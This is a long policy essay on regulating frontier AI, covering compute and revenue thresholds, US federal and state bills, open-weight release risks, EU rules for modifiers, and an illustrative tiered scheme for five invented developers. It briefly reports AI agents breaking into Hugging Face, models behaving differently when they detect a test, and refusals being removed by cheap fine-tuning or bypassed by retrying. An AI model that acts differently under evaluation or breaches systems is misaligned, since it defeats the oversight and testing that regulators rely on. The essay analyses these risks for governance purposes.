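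Appenzeller and Perault raise a different objection, that nobody can say what a model cost. One developer may spend $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million training. They estimate that up to 90 per cent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in research, data and failed attempts. Their best example is a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning produced by one of DeepSeek's own models. They put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000, and the cost of all the research behind the model, at both companies, at close to $1 billion.

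A law can avoid part of this confusion by counting only compute, valued at a standard price, as the Kill Switch Act does. It would still need to specify whose compute counts when several developers contribute to a model. The same question arises under SB 53 because it adds up the compute from a model's original training and later modifications.

### The investor's case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault propose basing thresholds on revenue instead. Revenue comes from the use of a model, which they think is what the law should regulate, and companies already calculate it. A firm with high revenue can pay lawyers and auditors. Training spending is a poor guide to whether a firm can do so, they argue, because a small developer may have to spend all its investors' money to catch up with larger rivals. A badly placed threshold would leave fewer competitors in the market.

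They wrote the article for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain if those start-ups had fewer duties. Its investments have included Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that was founded in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. A revenue threshold would exempt such a company however much compute it used.

The interest is clearest in the thresholds. The article suggests borrowing them from bills about the market power of online platforms, such as a $550 billion cutoff, and says that a Texas proposal's $100 billion revenue threshold would probably still separate small firms from large ones. OpenAI, the best-known AI developer, had annualised revenue of about $10 billion when the article appeared, so either threshold would have exempted it. The article also objects, more fairly, that a Colorado proposal to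 exempt firms below $5 million would still cover many start-ups.

The argument about affordability is sound for duties with a high fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, but it doesn't show that revenue should determine who has to test a model for dangerous abilities or report an accident. Revenue also comes late, since a developer has to release a model and find customers before it earns anything, and some of the worst accidents could happen during training or internal use.

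The Kill Switch Act makes this worse by measuring revenue from the system itself. It covers a system offered to others only if that system earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill wouldn't cover it unless it counted as a version of an older one. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems the developer hasn't offered to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident, because it began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

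### Testing the model, or looking at the whole company

A capability trigger, a test result that brings stricter duties into force, measures danger more directly than any of the other thresholds. It would impose strict duties on a cheap model that can guide an amateur through making a virus, but not on an expensive one that can only write advertising. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies should work out how much risk is acceptable and use this to help decide which capabilities should trigger precautions. The leading developers already use capability triggers in their safety frameworks. OpenAI applied one in August 2026, when it decided that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra.

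That decision also shows the main difficulty with capability triggers, which is that test results can be unclear. OpenAI chose to be cautious, but a developer in a hurry might have concluded that it had no proof of danger. Tests can also miss an ability because the testers gave the model poor instructions or too little time, or because the model behaved differently when it detected a test. Testing can't begin until a model at least partly exists, and a law can't use test results to decide which developers have to test. Capability triggers therefore need another threshold, most obviously compute, to determine who must.

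In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating the developer as a whole, with triggers such as its total spending on AI research and development. They point out that much of the risk comes from company practices that aren't specific to any one model, including how well a company guards its secrets and how it uses its own models internally. A threshold for a single model can also tempt a developer to design its models to avoid it.

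Suppose a developer trains five specialised models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each. Together they take 3 × 10^26, but none crosses the American threshold, so the developer has no duties under SB 53 or the federal bill. A chemical site with several poisons couldn't avoid duties this way, because the Seveso rules add up each substance's fraction of its threshold. Whether AI law should do the same depends on whether the models' dangers combine. They might if the models work together as agents, but the dangers of five unrelated models might stay separate, like those of chemical tanks in different towns.

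Total spending is also only a rough proxy for danger. A spending threshold would cover a company that spends heavily on harmless products and miss a small, efficient laboratory that makes a dangerous discovery. The FRONTIER Act limits the first problem by applying its spending test only to developers that have trained a frontier model. The bill would therefore not cover the developer with five smaller models, however much it spent. It does close one loophole by counting AI spending the same way however a company records it in its accounts, and by including affiliates.

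### Federal law and the states

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has held up a national standard for more than a year. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office cited the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what it meant. States could still protect children, regulate AI users and apply their general laws.

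Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline that would make federal law a floor by preempting only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and the bill will expire with the current Congress in January unless lawmakers pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling.

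The industry argues that companies need one set of rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses. His examples concerned age checks and privacy, where many small firms do face several laws at once. The argument is weaker for frontier laws, because a firm that can afford 10^26 FLOP of compute can usually afford legal advice on three similar statutes. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed speed-up in AI adoption.

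Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wants states to stay free to respond to new risks, though he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The June draft would have frozen some state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". His bill used the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. It failed in Utah's senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

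A federal floor seems the better choice while nobody knows which rules work, because it sets a minimum everywhere and lets states try stricter rules. But the thresholds make it difficult to decide which law is stricter. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework in California but not under the federal bill as introduced. The reverse would be true for a developer with $30 million in yearly revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over the same period. A court would have to choose whether to compare the laws as a whole or developer by developer.

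## Open-weight developers and firms that modify models

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model. Such an order works only if somebody can switch the model off. The developer of a closed model can do that, but once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies on their own machines, and neither the developer nor the government knows who they all are.

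### What stops working after release

If an open-weight developer learns a week after release that its model is good at writing malicious software, it can take the files off its website, publish a warning and release a safer version, but a criminal who has the old version has no reason to switch. The European Commission's power to have a model recalled has the same limit, since a recall would remove only the official copies.

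The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this loss of control as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer can still train its model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers hardly needed to do so, because DeepSeek's V4-Pro only occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by trying a few more times. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, helped to develop attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

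Imposing a duty on someone who can't carry it out makes little sense. The table sorts the main duties by when they apply and who can meet them. Hosts store a model's files or run the model for other people, and deployers build it into a product or service.

| When, and by whom | Duties | How well they work for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, by the developer | Test for dangerous abilities; document the model; protect the weights from theft | Well, if the tests allow for users who remove the safeguards |
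| After release, by the developer | Publish warnings; take in reports of incidents; release improved versions | Partly, because the developer depends on what others report, and users can ignore its warnings and new versions |
| After release, by hosts and deployers | Monitor use; filter requests; block abusive users; withdraw the model | Well for the copies they control, but not at all for private ones |

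An open-weight model needs harder tests before release than a closed one. A closed developer can test its model together with the filters around it, but an open-weight developer needs to know what its model can do after a hostile user has fine-tuned it, so its testers should try such fine-tuning themselves. The developer could also offer the model on its own servers for a few months and publish the weights only after seeing how people misuse it. That would delay the benefits of openness, but the developer could find and fix some problems before publishing the weights. Security against theft matters for a similar reason, because a thief who publishes the weights early takes away the developer's choice of whether and when to release them.

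### The argument over lighter duties

Open-weight developers give away something useful and can't easily pass compliance costs on to users who pay them nothing. AISI lists several benefits of open models. An organisation can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. It can also rely on the model staying the same, whereas a closed developer may change or retire a model its customers depend on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

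Competition is another benefit of open weights. Appenzeller, who argued for revenue thresholds, says in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that when a typical start-up in his firm's portfolio develops a model, it does so by improving an existing one. If heavy duties discouraged developers from publishing weights, many of these companies would have to rent access from a few large rivals. Open weights also spread power, because no company or government can cut off everybody who has a copy.

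Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

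The main argument against lighter duties is that nobody can undo a release. If a closed developer misjudges its model, the public is exposed until the developer notices, whereas the same mistake with an open-weight model exposes the public for as long as the model is useful to criminals. Open models are also cheap to run. One attempt at AISI's long hacking exercises cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. A developer with few paying customers also has little to lose when a stranger misuses its model.

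The benefits of open weights are a good reason to keep the rules affordable and to drop duties that an open-weight developer can't meet, but not to drop tests before release. A developer that has paid to train a highly capable model can usually pay to test it, and testing matters more when the developer can't recall the model after release.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release often reply that criminals already have other tools. What matters, on this view, is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available:

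marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

The harm added by publishing an open model depends on how soon criminals could get an equally capable one elsewhere. Suppose they would use a new open model to do $12 million of harm a month. If an equally capable open model is already available, publishing this one adds almost no harm. If none is available but another developer will publish one in four months, it adds about $48 million. If the next one is two years away, it adds $288 million.

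A criminal may be able to rent a closed model that is better than the open one, but its developer can watch what he does and block him. The danger the open model adds therefore depends on how much more help it gives him than he could get from the closed model despite its actual safeguards. If jailbreaks are easy, the open model adds less danger than it seems to.

The test is sound for a single release but can fail over a series. If officials allow any release that adds less than $1 million of harm a month, ten releases could add nearly $10 million a month, because each one raises the baseline for the next. Two developers can also each decide that waiting is pointless because the other will publish soon, even though each would have waited if the other had. A regulator would need to review the total added harm periodically, as well as assess each new model.

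### How far behind open models are

The gap between open and closed models shows roughly how long an ability stays behind a developer's safeguards. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The average gap was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to score higher.

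AISI measured only hacking. In its first test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February. AISI also ran simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps on a corporate network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the previous November. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a separate October estimate for hacking.

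| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged over many tests | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found that the gap for hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its own tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

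Epoch's estimate of the gap in general ability may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading closed developers also don't release some of their best models.

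Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's four-month lag because closed models had improved so much in that time. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

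The lag between closed and open models matters because defenders can use it to prepare. If companies with access to a new closed model found and fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws in their software each month, 66 per cent of the flaws would remain after four months and 35 per cent after ten. Attackers would therefore have nearly twice as many flaws to exploit if an open model with the same abilities arrived after four months instead of ten. If an open model were the first to have those abilities, defenders would have no time to prepare before attackers could use it.

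Even a long lag doesn't protect people whose software is out of date. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A lag may also help less against biological weapons, since developing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing software. A regulator could reasonably allow the delayed release of a model that adds to the risk of hacking, but refuse the release of one that adds to the risk of a pandemic.

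### The European exemption

The EU AI Act exempts developers of some open models from certain duties, mainly paperwork. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the developer of a qualifying model doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare it for firms that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about either.

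For a model to count as free and open-source under the Act, its developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, as does a requirement for companies with many users to buy a separate licence. The developer may sell optional support, and it may forbid dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate. Some open-weight models therefore don't qualify.

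The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that openness brings, but this reasoning doesn't extend to the extra duties for systemic risk. Inspecting published weights doesn't reveal whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, so someone has to test it, preferably before release.

Whether an open-weight model keeps its exemption depends largely on whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the line above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which puts it below the line. The original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is above the line at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but it scores only 126 on Epoch's index, compared with 148 for Kimi K2.5. Epoch also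 puts DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b below the line. The Commission can end such a model's exemption by designating it as having systemic risk, but only if officials notice the danger.

### A third of the original compute

A firm that modifies somebody else's model can become its "provider", the Act's term for the developer responsible for a model on the European market. The Commission considers the firm a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

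A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used, and Appenzeller complains that start-ups can't calculate such figures. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the Commission's fallback for a model with systemic risk is a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, the fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose.

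A firm that crosses the threshold by modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and data. If the model is classed as posing systemic risk, the firm takes on the full duties for systemic risk and must notify the Commission. The Commission expected few firms to cross the threshold at first.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) that its developer trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13). By the rule of thumb for training compute:

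original training: 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

one third of that: 4 × 10^24 FLOP

A ten-person firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of text about breaking into computer networks, which also wears away the model's habit of refusing. Its compute is:

modification: 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

This is one two-millionth of the compute used in the original training. On chips that run 10^15 operations a second and cost $2 an hour each, the computing costs less than $4, while reaching the one-third threshold would cost about $2.2 million. Failed attempts and collecting the text would cost far more than the $4. The firm may have made the model much more dangerous, but under the compute test it is not the provider and has no duties to the Commission.

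The Commission could argue that the firm had significantly changed the model's systemic risk and that the one-third figure is only an indication. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states more strictly that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. A small firm reading the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it had no duties. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

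The rule is better at exempting harmless modifications than at covering dangerous ones. A start-up that fine-tunes a model to read contracts will almost never reach the one-third compute threshold, so it can ignore these duties. Compute is a fair guide to how much work went into a modification, but removing a safeguard takes so little work that it can also fall below the threshold.

### Who should answer for a modification

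Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, set out three ways to deal with firms that modify AI models. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another developer's model by fine-tuning it, building software around it or other means. A modification can increase risk by improving the model's abilities or weakening its safeguards, even if the firm intends neither.

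Lawmakers could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test the modified model for new dangerous abilities and to report incidents. This would cover the ten-person firm. But there are many modifiers around the world, from individuals to large companies, and most do nothing dangerous. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to test their own version well. The law would need criteria to identify the few whose modifications are dangerous, and the example suggests that these should include what a modifier trains the model to do as well as how much compute it uses.

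Another option is to make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of modification. There are far fewer original developers than modifiers, and they have more money and expertise. A closed developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can refuse certain data or check the result. An open-weight developer loses that control on release, so it would have to try the obvious modifications beforehand and hold back the weights if the results were too dangerous. Each modification would cost a few dollars of computing, so the developer could try many of them, but it couldn't predict them all. A strict rule might also make developers forbid useful modifications.

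The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how the law on negligence and other civil wrongs applies to modifiers. This would help a careful start-up that doesn't know what is expected of it. It would do little about the firm in the example, which has few assets for a court to take, and nothing about an anonymous one.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both original developers and modifiers. They also recommend that whenever governments regulate original developers, they include some duties to deal with modification. They would place direct duties on modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order is sensible for closed models. For highly capable open models, direct duties on modifiers may be needed soon, because the original developer's precautions end at release and each new open model gives modifiers more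 to work with.

### Weights published abroad

The EU's rules apply wherever a developer is based. If a Chinese laboratory uploads a model to a public repository and people in the EU can download it, the European Commission regards the laboratory as having put it on the EU market. The laboratory, not the repository, is the provider. If the laboratory clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider instead, so companies can't avoid the rules by using a foreign supplier's model.

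Enforcement is harder against a laboratory with no office, staff or sales in the EU, which may ignore a fine. Unless its model has systemic risk, the open-source exemption also spares it from appointing a European representative, so the Commission has nobody in the EU to question. A laboratory that wants European business customers has more reason to cooperate.

The American thresholds would not cover many of these models even if their developers were American. Kimi K2.5's estimated compute is about a seventeenth of the 10^26 FLOP at which duties begin in California and under the federal bill. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't cover open ones so far.

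Appenzeller concludes that rules on how American companies build models may achieve little, because criminals can get powerful models from abroad. He would regulate harmful uses instead. His argument holds when releasing a model adds little marginal risk. Stopping an American developer from publishing a model no better than one a Chinese company has already released protects almost nobody and deprives the United States of a competitor. But if the American model is six months ahead of every other open model, keeping its weights private gives defenders up to six more months to prepare.

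His argument is also weaker against duties on hosts and deployers. American officials can require an American cloud company to monitor and block abuse of a model it runs for customers, whichever country the weights came from. A criminal could still run the model on his own hardware, but the largest models need expensive chips that many people who would misuse them don't have.

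## A tiered scheme applied to five developers

Under American AI laws, a developer's safety duties depend partly on its size. In the scheme described here, the safety outcomes a developer owes the public depend instead on its model's hazard. The developer's size affects only how much paperwork it must do and how much help and time it gets, and its conduct determines how closely officials supervise it. The scheme is an illustration assembled from published proposals, not a recommendation, and its dollar figures and deadlines are invented unless a source is named.

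### Which models need a full test

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in 2024, he said the key question in the debate was whether a threshold should depend on cost and computing power or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). The scheme uses both, with compute determining which models need a full test and the test result determining the duties.

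A developer must register any model it plans to train with more than 10^25 FLOP and submit it for testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard and expects it to rise so that it affects only a small number of systems. The lower threshold is easier to justify here because crossing it leads only to a test. The regulator can raise the threshold after a year in which every model just above it proved harmless.

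The regulator can also lower the compute threshold, since Ball expects an ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. The regulator runs a short automated test on models that anyone can use or download, to find efficient ones below the threshold. A model that does as well as one already under restrictions must take the full test, however little compute its developer used.

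Once one of a developer's models has raised serious concern, the regulator tests all of that developer's later models, including those used only internally. This prevents a developer from avoiding the rules by splitting its compute among several models. It also suits models that change often, and Ball notes that developers now update theirs almost weekly.

### What the test decides

The test covers the two questions that Anderljung and colleagues consider most informative: which dangerous abilities the model has, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. They suggest four risk classes, and the table gives each a short name. The duties mostly follow their proposal, but most of the rules for leaving a class are additions to it.

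| Class | What the test finds | What the developer owes | How the model leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Severe harm is very unlikely, even if users improve the model | Ordinary law, plus reports of serious incidents | Moves up as soon as new evidence shows a danger |
| Watched | No severe danger, but real uncertainty | Close monitoring; keeping the weights from high-risk parties | Becomes clear after 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk |
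| Restricted | Severe danger in some uses, but other uses are safe | Identity checks on customers; limits on fine-tuning; blocks on dangerous uses | Moves down after two independent tests, three months apart, find that the danger has gone |
| Withheld | Severe danger that safeguards can't reliably reduce | No release; strong protection from theft; further experiments only with the regulator's consent | Becomes restricted if a new safeguard passes an independent test |

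Anderljung and colleagues also propose minimum duties for frontier developers. A developer should assess the risks thoroughly, have outside experts examine the model, release it only on terms that match the assessed risk, and reassess it when new information appears. Under the scheme, these duties apply to every model that needs a full test. The developer also does a lighter assessment every three months, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest, and before any large update.

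A model can move to a lower tier without changing, because its marginal risk falls if similar abilities become widely available or, as Anderljung and colleagues note, if society's defences improve. But a developer can't move its model down by earning less or splitting into smaller companies, because neither makes the model safer.

### What size and conduct change

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists number of employees as a possible threshold, since small companies may lack the staff to comply. But an AI laboratory can have few employees and a huge number of chips, so the scheme instead measures size by annual revenue or annual AI spending, whichever is higher, counting affiliates.

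A developer below $50 million is small. It fills in a short standard form, has 90 days to correct paperwork, and can use a shared testing service at a reduced price. A developer above $1 billion is large. It must write a full safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough), has 30 days to correct paperwork, and pays the full cost of its tests. Developers in between write a shorter safety case and have 60 days to correct paperwork. No developer gets extra time to test a model before release or to report a serious incident.

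Every developer starts under ordinary supervision, with one planned visit a year if it has a watched, restricted or withheld model. After a serious breach, the visits become monthly for at least a year. If the developer breaks the rules again, inspectors move into its offices, an arrangement that Schuett and colleagues think might make sense for some regulators of frontier AI. A year without breaches brings supervision down one step, but good conduct never exempts a developer from testing.

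### Principles for some duties, rules for others

Lawmakers also have to decide how precisely to word each duty. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. It's easy to tell whether somebody has broken the speed limit, but 70 may be too fast on an icy road.

Schuett and colleagues would generally use precise rules only where experts understand the risk and know what behaviour reduces it. They also consider how much firms need certainty and how far firms' interests differ from the public's. They applied these criteria to nine safety practices and found reporting among the best candidates for precise rules, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security was an intermediate case. They would use broad principles for dangerous-capability tests, protection against misuse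 and checks on training data, since good practice there is still developing.

The scheme uses both precise rules and principles. Under the rules, a developer must register 30 days before training and report a serious incident within 72 hours. The duty to prevent a restricted model from giving serious help to an attacker is a principle, so a large developer has to work out how to meet it and then convince the regulator that it has.

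A ten-person firm may need something more definite than a principle. If a small developer passes the shared service's tests, the regulator presumes that the developer has met the principle, unless the developer knew of a danger the tests missed. EU law has a similar presumption for firms that follow certain official technical standards. Large developers don't get this presumption, because they have more money and skill to spend on passing a known test without becoming safer. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as an example of gaming the rules.

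Rules can be too detailed or too vague. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act for specifying governance and oversight processes in too much detail. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, and this scheme doesn't either. Two honest testers could therefore put the same model in different classes. If they do, the stricter class applies until a third tester decides.

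Schuett and colleagues expect the rules for AI to become more precise over time, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved from detailed rules towards principles from the 1990s. It did so because the detailed rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome.

### The five developers

The table applies the scheme to five invented developers. The last column shows the response to a breach that could endanger the public, except for the chatbot start-up, where it shows the response to a late report. All five would first get a letter for late paperwork.

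| Developer | Class of its model | Main duties | Who checks | First response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier company with $60 billion of revenue | Restricted | Check customers; block dangerous uses; retest before large updates | Outside testers assigned by the regulator | Order to restore the previous version |
| Laboratory with no revenue, training above 10^26 FLOP | Watched, until tests are complete | Protect the weights; allow tests during training; limit internal use | Outside testers assigned by the regulator | Order to pause training |
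| Open-weight developer a few months behind the frontier | Restricted, for hacking | Test the model without its safeguards; keep it on its own servers for now | Outside testers with access to the weights | Order to stop publication |
| Ten-person firm adapting an open model for biology | Restricted | Register; keep the adapted model on a secure server | The shared testing service | Model offline, and a visit from an adviser within two days |
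| Start-up with a small general chatbot | Clear | Report serious incidents | The regulator's automated test | Letter explaining the rule |

The closed frontier company's newest model can help scientists develop vaccines, but could help someone design a virus that evades them. Anderljung and colleagues use a similar system as their example of a model with severe risks and some safe uses. The company can sell the model widely with its most dangerous biological abilities blocked, and unlock them for laboratories whose identity and purpose it has checked. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that company frameworks and compute thresholds do little to specify who may obtain a dangerous ability, and proposes using the same thresholds and tests to decide who gets access.

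If the company releases a large update without testing it, the regulator orders it to restore the previous version that day. A $1 million fine would equal about nine minutes of the company's revenue.

The laboratory with no revenue spends $1.5 billion a year, so it counts as large. It is training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 30,000 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes 77 days and costs about $111 million. Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do, so it is in the watched class from the first day. Developers commonly save copies of a model during training, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing these so that a dangerous ability doesn't go unnoticed for months.

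If the laboratory refuses to hand over a copy, the regulator stops the run until it does. Idle chips cost $1.4 million a day, so the laboratory has a strong reason to cooperate even though it has no sales to lose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests applying further pressure by making access to the latest chips conditional on taking part in such a scheme.

The open-weight developer spends $300 million a year, which puts it in the middle size band. With its safeguards trained away, the model gives a novice little help with biological weapons, but is better at hacking than any model whose weights are already public. The developer can't check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, so it can't meet the duties of the restricted class if it publishes the weights. It can sell access through its own servers while software companies fix the flaws the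 model can find. The regulator reviews the case every three months, and allows the developer to publish the weights once publishing them would add little to the danger.

If the developer announces a release date before the tests are finished, the regulator orders it to wait. If it has already published the weights, hosting sites must remove the files and the regulator warns likely targets, but neither step recovers copies that people have already downloaded.

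For the biology firm, the scheme borrows a test that Williams and colleagues sketch for firms that modify models. Under this test, a firm that modifies an already regulated model has duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or has another reason to think its changes created an unacceptable risk. The biology firm removed a regulated model's refusals to discuss viruses because they got in the way of legitimate research. It must therefore register, then show either that it has not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has controlled the risk. It controls the risk by keeping the model on a secure server that only named scientists can use.

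A lower compute threshold for biology would not have caught this firm, because its fine-tuning used too little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses thresholds for particular fields, which are more useful for models trained from scratch. If the firm had failed to register, it would probably have been through ignorance. The adviser would help the firm test the model, and the regulator would not fine the firm if it cooperated, but the model would stay offline until the test was finished.

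The start-up's chatbot has 8 billion parameters. Training it on 2 trillion tokens took about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the amount at which the scheme requires a full test. The chatbot can answer simple questions about biology but can't help with advanced research. The start-up therefore has almost no duties under the scheme, though consumer law still applies if the chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice.

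### Too few testers

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning give median forecasts of 165 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP and 81 exceeding 10^26 by the end of 2028. They warn that such growth could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules. Retesting 165 models every three months would take 660 tests a year. If one team can do 25 a year, the regulator would need 27 teams for retesting alone, although developers will have retired some of the models by then.

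Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of teams to 13. It would be better to test clear models once a year and the others every three months. If 40 of the 165 models were not clear, this schedule would require 285 tests a year and 12 teams, without exempting any model.

The testers also have to be skilled, because shallow audits can give a false sense of assurance, as Anderljung and colleagues warn. Schuett and colleagues think a developer's own staff are best placed to find out what its model can do, so the scheme should require developers to lend engineers to the outside testers and share their best methods. Hiding a method that reveals a dangerous ability would count as a serious breach.

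### The cost to the laboratory and the biology firm

Suppose the laboratory spends $8 million on security, testing and its safety case. That is about 7 per cent of the computing cost of the training run, and its investors can probably afford it. Pausing the run for ten days to wait for testers would cost another $14 million. The scheme should therefore let training continue while testers examine a saved copy, and stop the run only if they find a serious danger or the laboratory breaks the rules.

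The biology firm, with revenue of $2 million, has a much harder time. Suppose that a good set of biological tests costs $3 million to develop and $20,000 each time somebody uses it. If *n* firms share the tests, each pays:

$3,000,000 / *n* + $20,000

If this firm bore the cost alone, it would pay more than its yearly revenue. Split among 100 firms, the cost falls to $50,000 each, or 2.5 per cent of this firm's revenue, and to $20,000 if the government pays for development. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies and support for smaller organisations, and a shared testing service would be one way to provide them. The service would need strong security, because somebody could learn from the tests how to make a weapon.

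Some firms may not need the tests. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though they think this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The scheme is stricter on modifiers than they favor for now, but it could adopt their suggested exemption for firms that modify a model whose original developer has shown it to be harmless even without safeguards. This would move much of the cost to the original developer, which is better able to pay.

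### Dangers that appear after release

Users may discover abilities that the testers missed, or build tools that make a model more dangerous. The retests every three months should find some of these dangers, but they are much less useful for published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them.

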